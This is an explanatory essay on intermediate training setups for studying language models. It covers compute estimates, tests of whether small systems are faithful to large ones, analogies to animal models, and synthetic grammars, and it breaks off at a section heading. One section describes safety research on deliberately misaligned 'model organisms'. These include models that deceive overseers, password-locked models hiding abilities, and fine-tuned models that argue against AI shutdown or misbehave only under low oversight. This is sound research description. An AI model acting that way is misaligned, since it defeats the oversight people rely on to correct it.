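# Intermediate model systems for the science of language models: designs between toy tasks and frontier models

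## Why researchers want systems between toy tasks and frontier models

An intermediate model system is a training setup for language models that is richer than a toy task but still cheap and open enough for controlled experiments. Researchers build such systems because neither toy tasks nor frontier models serve them well. A toy task is a small artificial problem, such as addition on a clock face. Researchers can completely analyse a network trained on one, but the task has little in common with human language. Frontier models, the most capable language models at a given time, show the behaviour that researchers want to explain, but they cost enormous sums to train and their makers usually keep them closed. Researchers can study an intermediate system in place of a frontier model, though how well it substitutes depends on the question.

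### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. If it gives probability p to the token that actually follows, the loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 10.8 when the model gives 50,000 tokens equal probability. During training, an optimiser averages this loss over a batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers it learns, slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats that step over a very large corpus.

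A training run starts from random weights and goes through its data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a researcher can compare two runs that differ only in their seeds to see how much of a result is luck. Engineers also save copies of the weights during a run, called checkpoints. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find out when an ability appeared or start a new branch from the middle of a run.

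Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the later training stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. It was then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected data, which was rich in mathematics, code and question answering and deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning. Training on another 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle. The remaining stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses; preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning.

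In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating text. Each attempt gets a score, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, the score is called a verifiable reward. Such a reward can carry very little information. For example, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on chess puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution is right and 0 otherwise.

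### The size of the gap

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run, its compute, puts small and large models on one scale. A short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 to the first 2. The formula goes back to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and has since been used beyond ordinary text. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023) applies it to lip-reading models, with video frames as tokens, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models of chemistry.

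The rule is approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) uses a component-by-component count for Llama 2 models and gets 1.12 times the short formula's result for the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.20 times for the 70-billion one. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8 for the factor and uses 6. Errors of that size hardly matter when the runs being compared differ by factors of thousands.

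Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²², operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, some 10,000 times as many. The estimate appears in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a forecasting question from September 2025. The table adds two of the systems above.

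| Training run | Operations | Grok 4 took more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pretraining budget in the chess sweep of Shen and colleagues | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 7.7 million |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | about 10,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining (by the formula) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 470 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

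No training compute figure from a developer or from Epoch AI has been found for the closed frontier models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it also estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The only available figures are outside guesses. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov supposes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, which would widen the gap to the 8-billion-parameter model to a factor of about 27,000. Figures for older closed models can be nearly as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels its entry for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus "low-precision" because Epoch inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. A newer model also doesn't always require a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used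 less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, though the total including experiments was probably higher.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. An experiment on pretraining needs at least two such runs, one with an intervention (a deliberate change to the data, the architecture or the training) and an otherwise identical control. With three seeds for each, one comparison at this scale would cost around $16.5 million, and each model would still use hundreds of times less training compute than Grok 4.

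### What each end lacks

In modular addition, the standard toy task, a network receives two numbers and must give the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number, just as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers have found that networks solve such tasks with Fourier features, which represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count this among the discoveries that have already prompted new theory. But modular addition has no rare words, no grammar, no facts that appear once in a million documents, and no sentences whose meaning depends on another sentence three pages earlier. Training also usually has only one stage, so researchers cannot use the task to study what reinforcement learning does to a skill learned in pretraining.

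The question makes sense for frontier models, but outsiders cannot run the experiment. They can prompt a closed model and read its answers, but they cannot inspect its weights or training corpus, return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain it with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues see complexity, not opacity, as the obstacle to a theory of deep learning, since every weight, gradient and loss value can be recorded during training. However, only those who control the training run can record them.

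Shen and colleagues describe problems besides secrecy that would remain even inside a frontier laboratory. Training corpora are so large and mixed that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning, and systematic sweeps over both stages cost too much. Most evaluations also record only whether the final answer was correct, not the steps that led to it.

When a model's weights are public but its training data is private, researchers can inspect the model and train it further, but they cannot tell what it was already trained on. Ettinger and colleagues point out that, until their own release, the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had built on such models. If the test questions were already in the mid-training data, an apparent gain in reasoning may have another cause.

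### Control, cost and resemblance

The designer of an intermediate system must trade off experimental control, cost and resemblance to the large model. Experimental control means being able to change one thing while holding the rest fixed, and knowing what is in the data. Cost determines how many sizes, seeds and control runs the budget allows. Resemblance is how closely the small model matches the large one's data, architecture and sequence of training stages.

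The chess system illustrates this trade-off. Shen and colleagues write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81, and pretrain on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They can filter the games by player strength, which gives them much more precise control over the data than a web crawl would. The puzzles have known solutions, so a program can check every move. The models have from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, small enough for the team to try 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The system resembles frontier models in its standard architecture and the order of its training stages (pretraining, fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning), but it leaves out language, and even the models' "reasoning" consists of chess moves.

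The design alone can't show how much that matters. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and report the same pattern in how pretraining shapes later gains. This supports that one result, but it doesn't show that chess can substitute for language in general. A small system is faithful for a given kind of result if that result also holds in the larger system, and this needs a separate test for each kind of result.

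Olmo 3, by contrast, uses real text and the full pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues published its data and intermediate checkpoints, but the checkpoints cover only a few runs, and repeating one with a change takes a lot of compute. They therefore also released smaller samples of the data, 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training, for people with less compute.

A good intermediate system must be small enough to keep repeated experiments affordable, but large enough to show the effect being studied. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to do the task at all, which leaves nothing to compare. When Ettinger and colleagues used small models to make decisions about the large one, the small models scored no better than chance on some tests, and on others the differences between them could not be distinguished from noise. In the chess system, the models rarely solve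 the hardest of the five classes of puzzle, so Shen and colleagues leave that class out of their overall scores.

### From fruit flies to a theory of learning

Biologists have long studied other organisms to learn about humans. In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) notes that the foundations of human genetics came mostly from peas, molds, fruit flies and mice, and that the organisers of the Human Genome Project used yeast and fly genomes to guide their analysis of the human one. He compares the fruit fly to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits on which researchers first tried many methods that later became standard in deep learning.

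He saw three problems with MNIST. It barely separates good ideas from bad ones, since a simple linear classifier reaches 94% accuracy and better networks all exceed 99%. At 784 numbers per image, it is larger than a toy dataset needs to be. It is also a fixed collection, so an experimenter cannot adjust the noise.

His replacement, MNIST-1D, is a program that generates data. It starts from ten hand-made curves of 12 points, one for each digit, then pads, shifts and scales them, adds noise and a slope, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. The default set has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. A linear classifier gets 32% right, a fully connected network 68%, and a convolutional network, which is designed to exploit relationships between neighbouring points, 94%. When Greydanus shuffled the order of the points, the convolutional network dropped to 56% while the fully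 connected one stayed at 68%. This is strong evidence that the convolutional network's advantage came from the spatial structure. The whole set of benchmarks takes a few minutes to reproduce.

Greydanus also used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the nonlinear step inside each artificial neuron. It clearly beat the usual choices on that dataset, but ranked in the middle on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. He suspected that repeating the search on larger models and datasets would improve the function, and he argued that small-scale research should always consider how to scale up. A simpler interpretation is that a finding can be solid in a small system and still fail to carry over to larger ones.

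Six years later, theorists still describe a gap. Simon and colleagues begin their list of open directions with two missing pieces, the first of which is a solvable model of learning that is both deep and nonlinear. Current theory relies mainly on deep linear networks and kernel methods. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence. Its weights influence each other during training, so the dynamics are nonlinear, but the trained network can only compute a linear function of its input. Kernel methods do learn nonlinear functions of the data, but their parameters follow linear dynamics. Theorists have combined both kinds of nonlinearity in a few special cases but have no general framework for doing so.

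The second missing piece is an account of natural data. Networks succeed because they find structure in text and images, so a theory of what they learn has to include that structure in some form, but nobody knows which form. Simon and colleagues suggest that a model may learn mostly from a small set of statistics of the data, and ask which statistics these are and whether they change during training. They concede that the systems researchers can explain theoretically today are very primitive compared with large language models. In the near term, they hope for partial theories of single components, which have already helped with practical problems such as choosing training settings for large models.

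Intermediate systems let researchers test proposed solutions to deep nonlinear learning with repeatable measurements that take little compute, though they do not make the problem solvable. They may help more with the problem of natural data, because an experimenter who builds the corpus can add or remove a statistical property and observe how the network's behavior changes.

### Ways of filling the gap

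Some researchers generate artificial text by formula and fit the formula to measured statistics of natural language, so that they know exactly what there is to learn. Others keep real English but restrict its content or amount, using simple stories or corpora about as large as a child's experience of language. Synthetic skill tasks isolate single abilities so that researchers can compare architectures on them. In a related design, the model trains on synthetic sequences first and natural text afterwards, which shows what the early training contributes. With open model families, one developer pays for realistic pretraining and everybody can study the result. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with weights, the full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Other teams repeat a pretraining run after adding or removing chosen documents, and compare it with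 a control run. For reinforcement learning, the cheapest approach is to take a small open model already pretrained by others and train it on puzzles whose answers a program can check. A stricter version, which includes the chess system, uses only models whose pretraining data are known, so that researchers can separate what reinforcement learning added from what was there before. Theorists have also proposed a shared set of phenomena for rival theories to explain. Developers have long used small training runs to choose between options for a large one, so researchers can count how often the small run identifies the best option.

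## What makes a small system faithful to a large one

A claim that a small system is faithful to a large one has to specify both systems and the kind of result. For example, a small system may correctly predict which of two data mixtures is better for the large model but be useless for studying how that model does arithmetic.

Biologists have the same problem with laboratory animals. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, argue that a model is valid only for particular research questions. They compare two strains of mice that model Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that slowly destroys a brain region that controls movement. R6/2 mice develop symptoms quickly, which suits short experiments but differs from the slow course of the disease in adult patients. In zQ175 mice the cells deteriorate gradually, so researchers can study the stage before symptoms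 appear, but the mice show no overt death of neurons.

Two terms from the philosophy of biology make such claims easier to state. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, use "representational target" for the phenomenon that researchers study in an organism and "representational scope" for the range of other organisms to which they apply the results. When a physiologist studies a frog's lungs, the target may be respiration and the scope all mammals. In the chess system of Shen and colleagues, the target is how pretraining shapes later gains from reinforcement learning. They hope the scope includes language models, but so far they have checked only one. Ankeny and Leonelli point out that researchers often assume a project's scope before it has been shown, because the evidence for it has to come from outside the project.

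### Five tests

Researchers can compare a small system with a large one in at least five ways, and a match in one does not guarantee a match in the others.

**Data.** The small system's training corpus should match the large system's on measured statistics, such as word frequencies or the rate at which the dependence between two words weakens with distance. If the corpus is artificial, it should preferably also match natural text on some statistics that its designer did not fit. A corpus with the right word frequencies still fails if the beginning of a document has no bearing on its end. Even a match shows only that the training data are alike. Athéa and Heck describe a similar problem with genes. *Salpingoeca rosetta*, a distant relative of animals, has a version of a gene for an important protein in nerve connections, but its protein sits in the cell nucleus and has an unrelated function.

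A small system is faithful to a large one in **behaviour** if it does the same things and learns them in a similar way. Its abilities should appear in the same order as the large model's, and its learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training, should have the same shape after rescaling. It is not faithful if it reaches a similar final score in a different way, for instance by learning gradually what the large model learns suddenly.

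A small system is faithful in mechanism if it produces the behaviour through the same internal computation as the large one. Researchers check this by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring what the model can no longer do. The system passes if both models have parts that do the same job, and if removing those parts damages the same ability while leaving others intact. It fails if the large model gets the same answers in another way, much as amphibians process vision mainly in a structure called the tectum and humans mainly in the cortex. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one because other parts of the network may take over from the one removed, just as other genes sometimes compensate when biologists disable one.

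A small system is faithful to a large one under intervention if the same change has an effect of the same sign and similar size in both, each measured against a control run. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as similar, perhaps within a factor of two. They also need a common scale, since a 0.02 drop in loss may take little compute to achieve in a small model and a lot in a large one. One solution is to express each gain as the extra compute that would have produced it.

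A small system preserves ranking if several options come out in the same order as they do in the large one. This is enough for a developer who only has to choose a data mixture. A system that gets the sign of every pairwise difference right also gets the ranking right, but it may still be badly wrong about the sizes of those differences.

Athéa and Heck's framework has four kinds of similarity between a model and its target: material, function, phenomena, and response to manipulation. They grade each similarity by how directly researchers measured it in both systems and how well the two results agree. By this standard, comparisons with closed frontier models are limited, because outsiders can compare little besides final behaviour. In practice, the "large system" in a faithfulness test is usually an open model or one the researchers trained themselves.

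### A worked example of ranking

Suppose a team trains a small and a large model on each of five data mixtures. The table gives invented accuracies in percent.

| Mixture | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 64 |
| B | 41 | 63 |
| C | 38 | 55 |
| D | 39 | 54 |
| E | 30 | 50 |

Five mixtures form ten pairs. The small models rank eight pairs correctly and two incorrectly (A against B and C against D). Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the option that wins at small scale also wins at large scale, so here it is 80%.

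The effect sizes are still wrong. Mixture A beats D by 1 point in the small models and 10 in the large ones, while C beats E by 8 points in the small models and only 5 in the large ones. Someone who saw only the small runs would conclude that the team should avoid E and that the other four hardly differ, but in the large models the widest gap between adjacent mixtures in the ranking is the 8 points between B and C.

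Decision accuracy also doesn't measure how many points the team loses by choosing wrongly. With these figures it would choose B and lose 1 point compared with A. If the small models had ranked them C, A, B, D, E, they would still have got eight pairs right, but the team would have chosen C and lost 9 points.

Random guessing picks the right member of each pair half the time, so chance is 50%. With only five options, however, a random order scores 80% or more about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders get at least eight of the ten pairs right. With ten options and 45 pairs, a random order scores that high less than 1% of the time.

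Near-ties and seed noise limit decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small and large runs rank the same way. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1 point. If one data mixture is truly 3 points better than another, a single run of each will order them correctly 98% of the time. If the true gap is 1 point, this drops to 76%, and averaging over four seeds per mixture raises it to 92%. The large runs are noisy too, and few teams can afford to repeat them. With a true gap of 1 point at both scales and one run of each mixture at each scale, the small and large results would agree only 64% of the time, even though the small system is perfectly faithful for that pair. The decision accuracies researchers have measured on real data mixtures therefore depend partly on how many near-ties each set contained.

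### Face, construct and predictive validity

Psychiatric researchers had to judge animal models of depression without being able to ask an animal whether it was depressed. Willner's *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984) assessed 18 such models for predictive, face and construct validity. Five could be assessed only for predictive validity, seven for predictive and face validity, and six could potentially have all three.

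In *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, Van den Berg (2022) explains the three criteria with Willner's own cases. One is learned helplessness, in which dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later accepted shocks passively even when they could escape.

- Face validity is resemblance. Helpless animals show many symptoms similar to those of depressed people, but helplessness also accompanies other disorders, so the resemblance is not specific to depression.
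- Predictive validity is success in identifying treatments. A good model responds to drugs that work in patients, does not respond to drugs that don't, and ranks drugs by potency as they rank in the clinic. Various antidepressants reversed learned helplessness, and the ineffective drugs that researchers tried did not.
- Construct validity requires that the behaviour in the animal and the feature of the illness both have a clear interpretation, that they correspond, and that the feature really is related to the illness. Infant monkeys separated from their mothers resemble human infants in the same situation, presumably for the same reason. However, researchers disagreed about whether this infant condition has much to do with depression in adults.

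The data and behaviour tests mostly establish face validity, the mechanism test addresses construct validity, and the intervention and ranking tests address predictive validity. Face validity is the easiest of the three to see and to overrate. A small model that writes out steps before its answer appears to reason like a large one, but only an experiment can show whether either model's answer depends on the steps.

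Willner's predictive criterion separates two kinds of error that decision accuracy combines. Greydanus's learned activation function, which lost its lead on larger images, was a false positive. A false negative is an option that fails in the small system but would have helped the large one. Developers rarely discover false negatives because they have little reason to spend money testing a failed option at large scale. Researchers measuring decision accuracy have to train even the options that failed in the small system at large scale.

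According to *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, there is no universally accepted standard for judging animal models, and Belzung and Lemoine have expanded Willner's three criteria to nine. Athéa and Heck note that researchers can confirm predictive validity only after the fact. They also note that some rodent tests for depression involve behaviour that no human shows, and that researchers accept these tests mainly because existing antidepressants reverse the behaviour. A model trusted for this reason may miss a treatment that works differently. Similarly, a small system that has ranked many data filters correctly provides little evidence about how well it would rank new architectures.

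In their review *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, Belzung and Lemoine distinguish external validity (whether a result applies beyond the sample) from internal validity (whether the experiment was sound). They observe that since the 1960s authors have worried more about external validity. For language models, internal validity depends on control runs, enough seeds and evaluations that can detect the effect. If a result does not replicate with a second seed in the small system, there is no finding to extend to the large one.

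### Specimens and constructs

Philosophers disagree about what justifies biologists in applying findings about flies to humans. In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie contrast the fruit fly with Vito Volterra's equations for populations of predators and prey. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become relatively more common in the Adriatic after the First World War nearly stopped fishing there. His equations kept each population's effect on the other and left out almost everything else. He knew exactly what was in his model, so he could ask whether real fisheries shared its key features. A fruit fly, by contrast, is a specimen of the class that biologists want to understand, and much of what is in it is unknown.

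Levy and Currie describe three ways of generalising from a specimen. A biologist can look for the feature directly in other species, in which case the specimen only helps her decide where to look. She can use circumstantial evidence, as Hodgkin and Huxley did after working out how nerve cells fire in squid. Earlier experiments had shown that changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms, which suggested that these organisms shared the mechanism. Or she can rely on shared ancestry, since evolution tends to preserve basic mechanisms.

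Intermediate systems include both constructs and specimens. A corpus generated by formula is a construct, like Volterra's equations. Its designer knows what it contains but has to argue that language shares the important features. A small language model trained on web text is more like a specimen. It shares no evolutionary ancestors with a frontier model, but it often has the same architecture and training objective, and much of the same data. These similarities are circumstantial evidence, of the kind Hodgkin and Huxley used, that the small model is faithful to the large one. The evidence weakens as the developers of large models change their methods.

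The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) finds the scope of artificial networks as model organisms for animals and people unclear, partly because they share no evolutionary history with any animal and partly because their mechanisms are only partially understood. When one language model stands in for another, the concern about history matters much less, but the concern about mechanisms still applies in full. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, disagrees with Levy and Currie and argues that model organisms do represent their targets, provided that an appropriate mapping translates properties of the organism into properties of the target. The mapping may be far from identity. For example, if a gain of 1 point in a small model reliably meant a gain of 3 in a large one, a researcher who knew this could use the small model even though its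 raw effect sizes were wrong.

### What "model organism" means in AI research

Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term "model organism" for a standardised organism that many researchers study from different angles, so that their findings accumulate and allow comparison with other species. Among language models, an open model family with public checkpoints and shared tools comes closest to this.

In AI safety research, "model organism" usually means a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad property. The usage goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic to create small demonstrations of dangerous failures, such as a model that deceives its overseers. The proposal describes a trade-off in how heavily researchers steer the model. A heavily steered demonstration proves only that the behaviour is possible, while behaviour that arises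 in realistic training meant to prevent it is evidence about how likely it is in practice.

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* divides model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms stress-test a safety technique by making the problem as hard as possible. For example, a password-locked model hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Natural organisms come from plausible changes to a training pipeline and show what such changes cause, as when fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers train constructed organisms directly to have a property, using methods no developer would use in practice, so that they can study how a model with that property behaves. Ward suggests building constructed organisms in several independent ways and trusting the behaviours they share.

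*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents five models made by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One leaves out safety warnings, one argues against shutting down AI systems, one endorses bad arguments, one recommends short-term temptations, and one stops partway through a list of tasks. Each misbehaves only when its instructions suggest little oversight. Each also has a control model fine-tuned on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers. Without the controls, a detection method might pick up traces of the fine-tuning and appear to have found the bad behaviour.

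Athéa and Heck divide animal models of human disease into exemplars, in which the phenomenon occurs naturally, and surrogates, in which researchers induce some features of a disease that the animal would not develop by itself. Most deliberately misaligned language models are surrogates, and like the animal ones, they can reproduce the behaviour being studied but have a different underlying cause. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes validating the models on several criteria, including how natural their internal activations and written reasoning are.

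An intermediate model system is a whole training setup, so it overlaps most with Ward's natural organisms. Researchers change something in training and observe the consequences, good or bad.

### From toy to real in small steps

Researchers can build systems that lie between two distant ones instead of comparing the two directly. Ziming Liu recommends this as a general method in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026). He treats the network and the data as separate parts, each of which can be simple or complex. Much of machine learning theory concerns simple networks on simple data, while mainstream AI uses complex networks on complex data. Liu calls any setup a toy model unless both its network and its data are complex, so his use of the term covers more than modular addition and similar tasks.

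His method is to interpolate between the toy model and the real one by changing one feature at a time, in small steps, until the first has become the second. If researchers understand the toy model and the real one behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the way, either sharply or smoothly. The point where it changes shows which feature matters.

Liu describes two projects he supervised. In one, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, behaved unexpectedly on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A student reproduced the effect with a small network and points in two dimensions, but it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the measure that worked in the toy setting did not transfer. Liu advised keeping the large network and simplifying only the photographs, to one prototype image for each of the ten classes. In the other project, a student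 built a simple dataset that failed to show the behaviour of the real data, and attempts to make it more complex didn't help. The group then realised that they could simplify the real data by adjusting one of its parameters. Liu offers these projects as lessons in method and does not report how often interpolation succeeds.

For a language model, one path could start with modular addition, then put the sums into sentences, mix those sentences with ordinary text, and finally enlarge the network. At each step, the researchers would repeat whichever of the five tests suits their question. Any single path can miss interactions between features. Five features that are each either simple or realistic have 32 combinations, and a path that changes one feature at a time covers only six. If a result fails only when long documents and a large network occur together, researchers following one path will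 attribute the failure to whichever they introduced second. They can check this by taking another path, though this requires more experiments.

### Different reasons, and effects that need scale

The strongest objection to small systems begins with a point Liu makes himself, that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one or work there for entirely different reasons. If a result carries over only by coincidence, it gives no reason to trust that the next one will.

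One reply is to compare mechanisms, and the comparison need not be complete. Athéa and Heck describe the philosopher Daniel Steel's method of comparative process tracing. Researchers establish the causal pathway in the model, identify the points where the target is most likely to differ, and check whether the differences there are large enough to matter. For example, rats and mice process the carcinogen aflatoxin B1 in broadly similar ways, but mice have an extra means of detoxifying it that humans lack, so rats are the better guide to the danger for people. With language models, the points to check would be those where the architecture, data or training stages differ, though checking them requires access to the large model's weights.

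Another reply is that prediction does not require a shared mechanism. If small runs have ranked many data mixtures correctly, a developer can reasonably rely on them to choose between similar mixtures, just as a record of drugs that worked alike in mice and humans supports a guess about a related drug. But this track record does not explain why the predictions hold, and it does not help the developer recognize a new kind of mixture for which they might fail.

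The second part of the objection is that some phenomena exist only at scale, as with the tests on which the small Olmo 3 models scored at chance. Sometimes the scoring creates this threshold. Suppose a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right, with the same independent probability for each. At 70% per token, it gets the whole answer right 0.08% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 99% about 82%. If an evaluation counts only complete answers, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the per-token probability would have shown steady progress in much smaller models.

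A small system that really lacks the phenomenon can still serve as a contrast. Biologists study naked mole rats because they resist cancer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such animals negative models. Similarly, researchers can train models of increasing size and look for what changes when the behaviour appears. Small systems can also refute a theory meant to cover all networks, because one clear exception of any size is enough.

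Claims about large models still need to be tested at larger scale. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu first studied Canon layers, small connections between neighbouring tokens, on synthetic tasks and later tested them in larger runs on ordinary text. If even graded measures stay flat at every model size researchers can afford, they have to study the phenomenon in larger models or leave the question open.

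## Artificial text fitted to the statistics of natural language

An experimenter who generates a corpus from a set of rules can calculate the lowest possible loss and produce as much text as she needs. But the text isn't natural language, so she has to choose which features of natural language to copy. Researchers have concentrated on four: how often each word occurs, how quickly the dependence between two words fades with distance, how much a longer context helps to predict the next word, and how phrases nest inside larger phrases. She can measure the first three in real text and try to match them, but nesting has to come from the form of the rules that generate the corpus.

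### The quantities to fit

Word frequencies in natural language follow Zipf's law. The r-th most common word occurs roughly 1/r as often as the most common one, so the tenth is about a tenth as frequent as the first. A corpus that violates this law is unlike natural language, but artificial text can easily follow it and may still be unlike language in other ways. One of the artificial languages in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) draws every word independently from a generalised Zipf distribution, so its word frequencies are realistic but its word order has no structure. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) chooves even letters and spaces at random. Short words are still far more common than long ones, and there is a long tail of rare words, although all words of the same length are equally likely. Zipf-like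 patterns also appear in the tokens of image-compression networks, according to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026).

The second quantity is correlation at a distance. For two tokens a and b, it compares how often b stands n places after a with how often this would happen by chance:

C(n) = P(a, then b after n places) − P(a) × P(b)

The correlation between "New" and "York" at distance 1 is clearly positive. Researchers compute the correlation for all pairs of tokens and summarise the table of results by one number, such as its largest singular value, which measures the table's strongest pattern. In natural text this number falls roughly as a power of the distance, n^(−β), so doubling the distance divides it by 2^β. If each word depended only on the word before it, the correlation would fall exponentially and soon vanish.

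The third is conditional entropy, H(n), the average uncertainty about the next token for a predictor that knows the previous n tokens and the true probabilities. No model that sees only n tokens can have a lower loss. H(n) falls as the context grows, and a common hypothesis is that it approaches its floor as a power law:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

### Grammars that build text as a tree

A probabilistic context-free grammar produces nested structure using hidden symbols, visible words, and rules with probabilities for replacing the symbols. For example, "sentence" might become "noun phrase, verb phrase", and "noun phrase" might become "the dog" with probability 0.6 or "a cat" with probability 0.4. The generator starts with the top symbol and keeps replacing symbols until only words remain. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol being replaced, not on its neighbours.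 Words at opposite ends of a sentence can still depend on each other, because they descend from the same symbol.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a version of such a grammar described by four numbers. Every level of the tree has v symbols. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, each rule replaces it with s symbols of the level below, and there are L levels of rules. The designer picks the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. No two symbols may produce the same group of s symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can work back up the tree. This requires m × v to be no larger than v^s, the number of possible groups.

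In the original version, the top symbol is a class and the network has to name the class from the finished string. Suppose there are 8 classes and v = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3. The class becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 replacements with four options each, so each class has 4^7 = 16,384 strings and the whole task has 8 × 4^7 = 131,072.

A network that memorised strings would have to see a large share of them. Deep networks need far fewer. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues counted how many examples a deep convolutional network needed to bring its error below a tenth of the error from random guessing, and found that the number followed

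P* ≈ (number of classes) × m^L

In the worked case this is 8 × 4^3 = 512 examples, or one string in 256. The formula is an approximation that improves as m grows, so 512 is a rough figure. A fourth level would raise the requirement only to 2,048 but would multiply the number of strings by 65,536.

### Why so few examples are enough

The network can learn the rules because small parts of the string already carry information about the class. For example, a class determines the first two positions through three choices of rule, one per level, which makes 4^3 = 64 routes. These routes lead to 32 permitted pairs, so each pair gets 2 routes on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes varies between pairs, with a typical deviation of √2, or 71% of the average. The network can learn from this variation, because if many routes lead from class 3 to a certain pair, seeing that pair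 is evidence for class 3.

The training set has to be large enough to distinguish the signal from chance fluctuations. With P examples, a given pair appears in a given class about P/(8 × 32) times. At 512 examples that is 2 appearances, with chance fluctuations of √2, which is again 71% of the expected count. The signal therefore equals the noise at exactly the P* given by the formula. With ten times as many examples, the noise would drop to 22% of the expected count.

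The signal also shows which pairs are synonyms, meaning the four pairs that can replace the same hidden symbol. Synonyms share everything above them in the tree, so they occur equally often in each class. A network can group them and treat each group as one symbol, turning a string of eight into a string of four, then two, then one. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the network's internal activations changed. The activations stopped responding to the swaps at about the number of training examples the network needed to learn the task.

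As a control, they also built a version in which every pair was equally common in every class, which removed the local correlations but kept the hierarchy. Deep networks trained on this version did little better than guessing even after seeing more than 90% of all strings, particularly when there were more than two symbols. Depth matters too, since networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all strings even with the correlations present. By the same theory, a clustering algorithm could learn from about 181 examples, which is 512 divided by the square root of the number of classes, so 512 is not a limit on learning in general.

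### From classes to the next token

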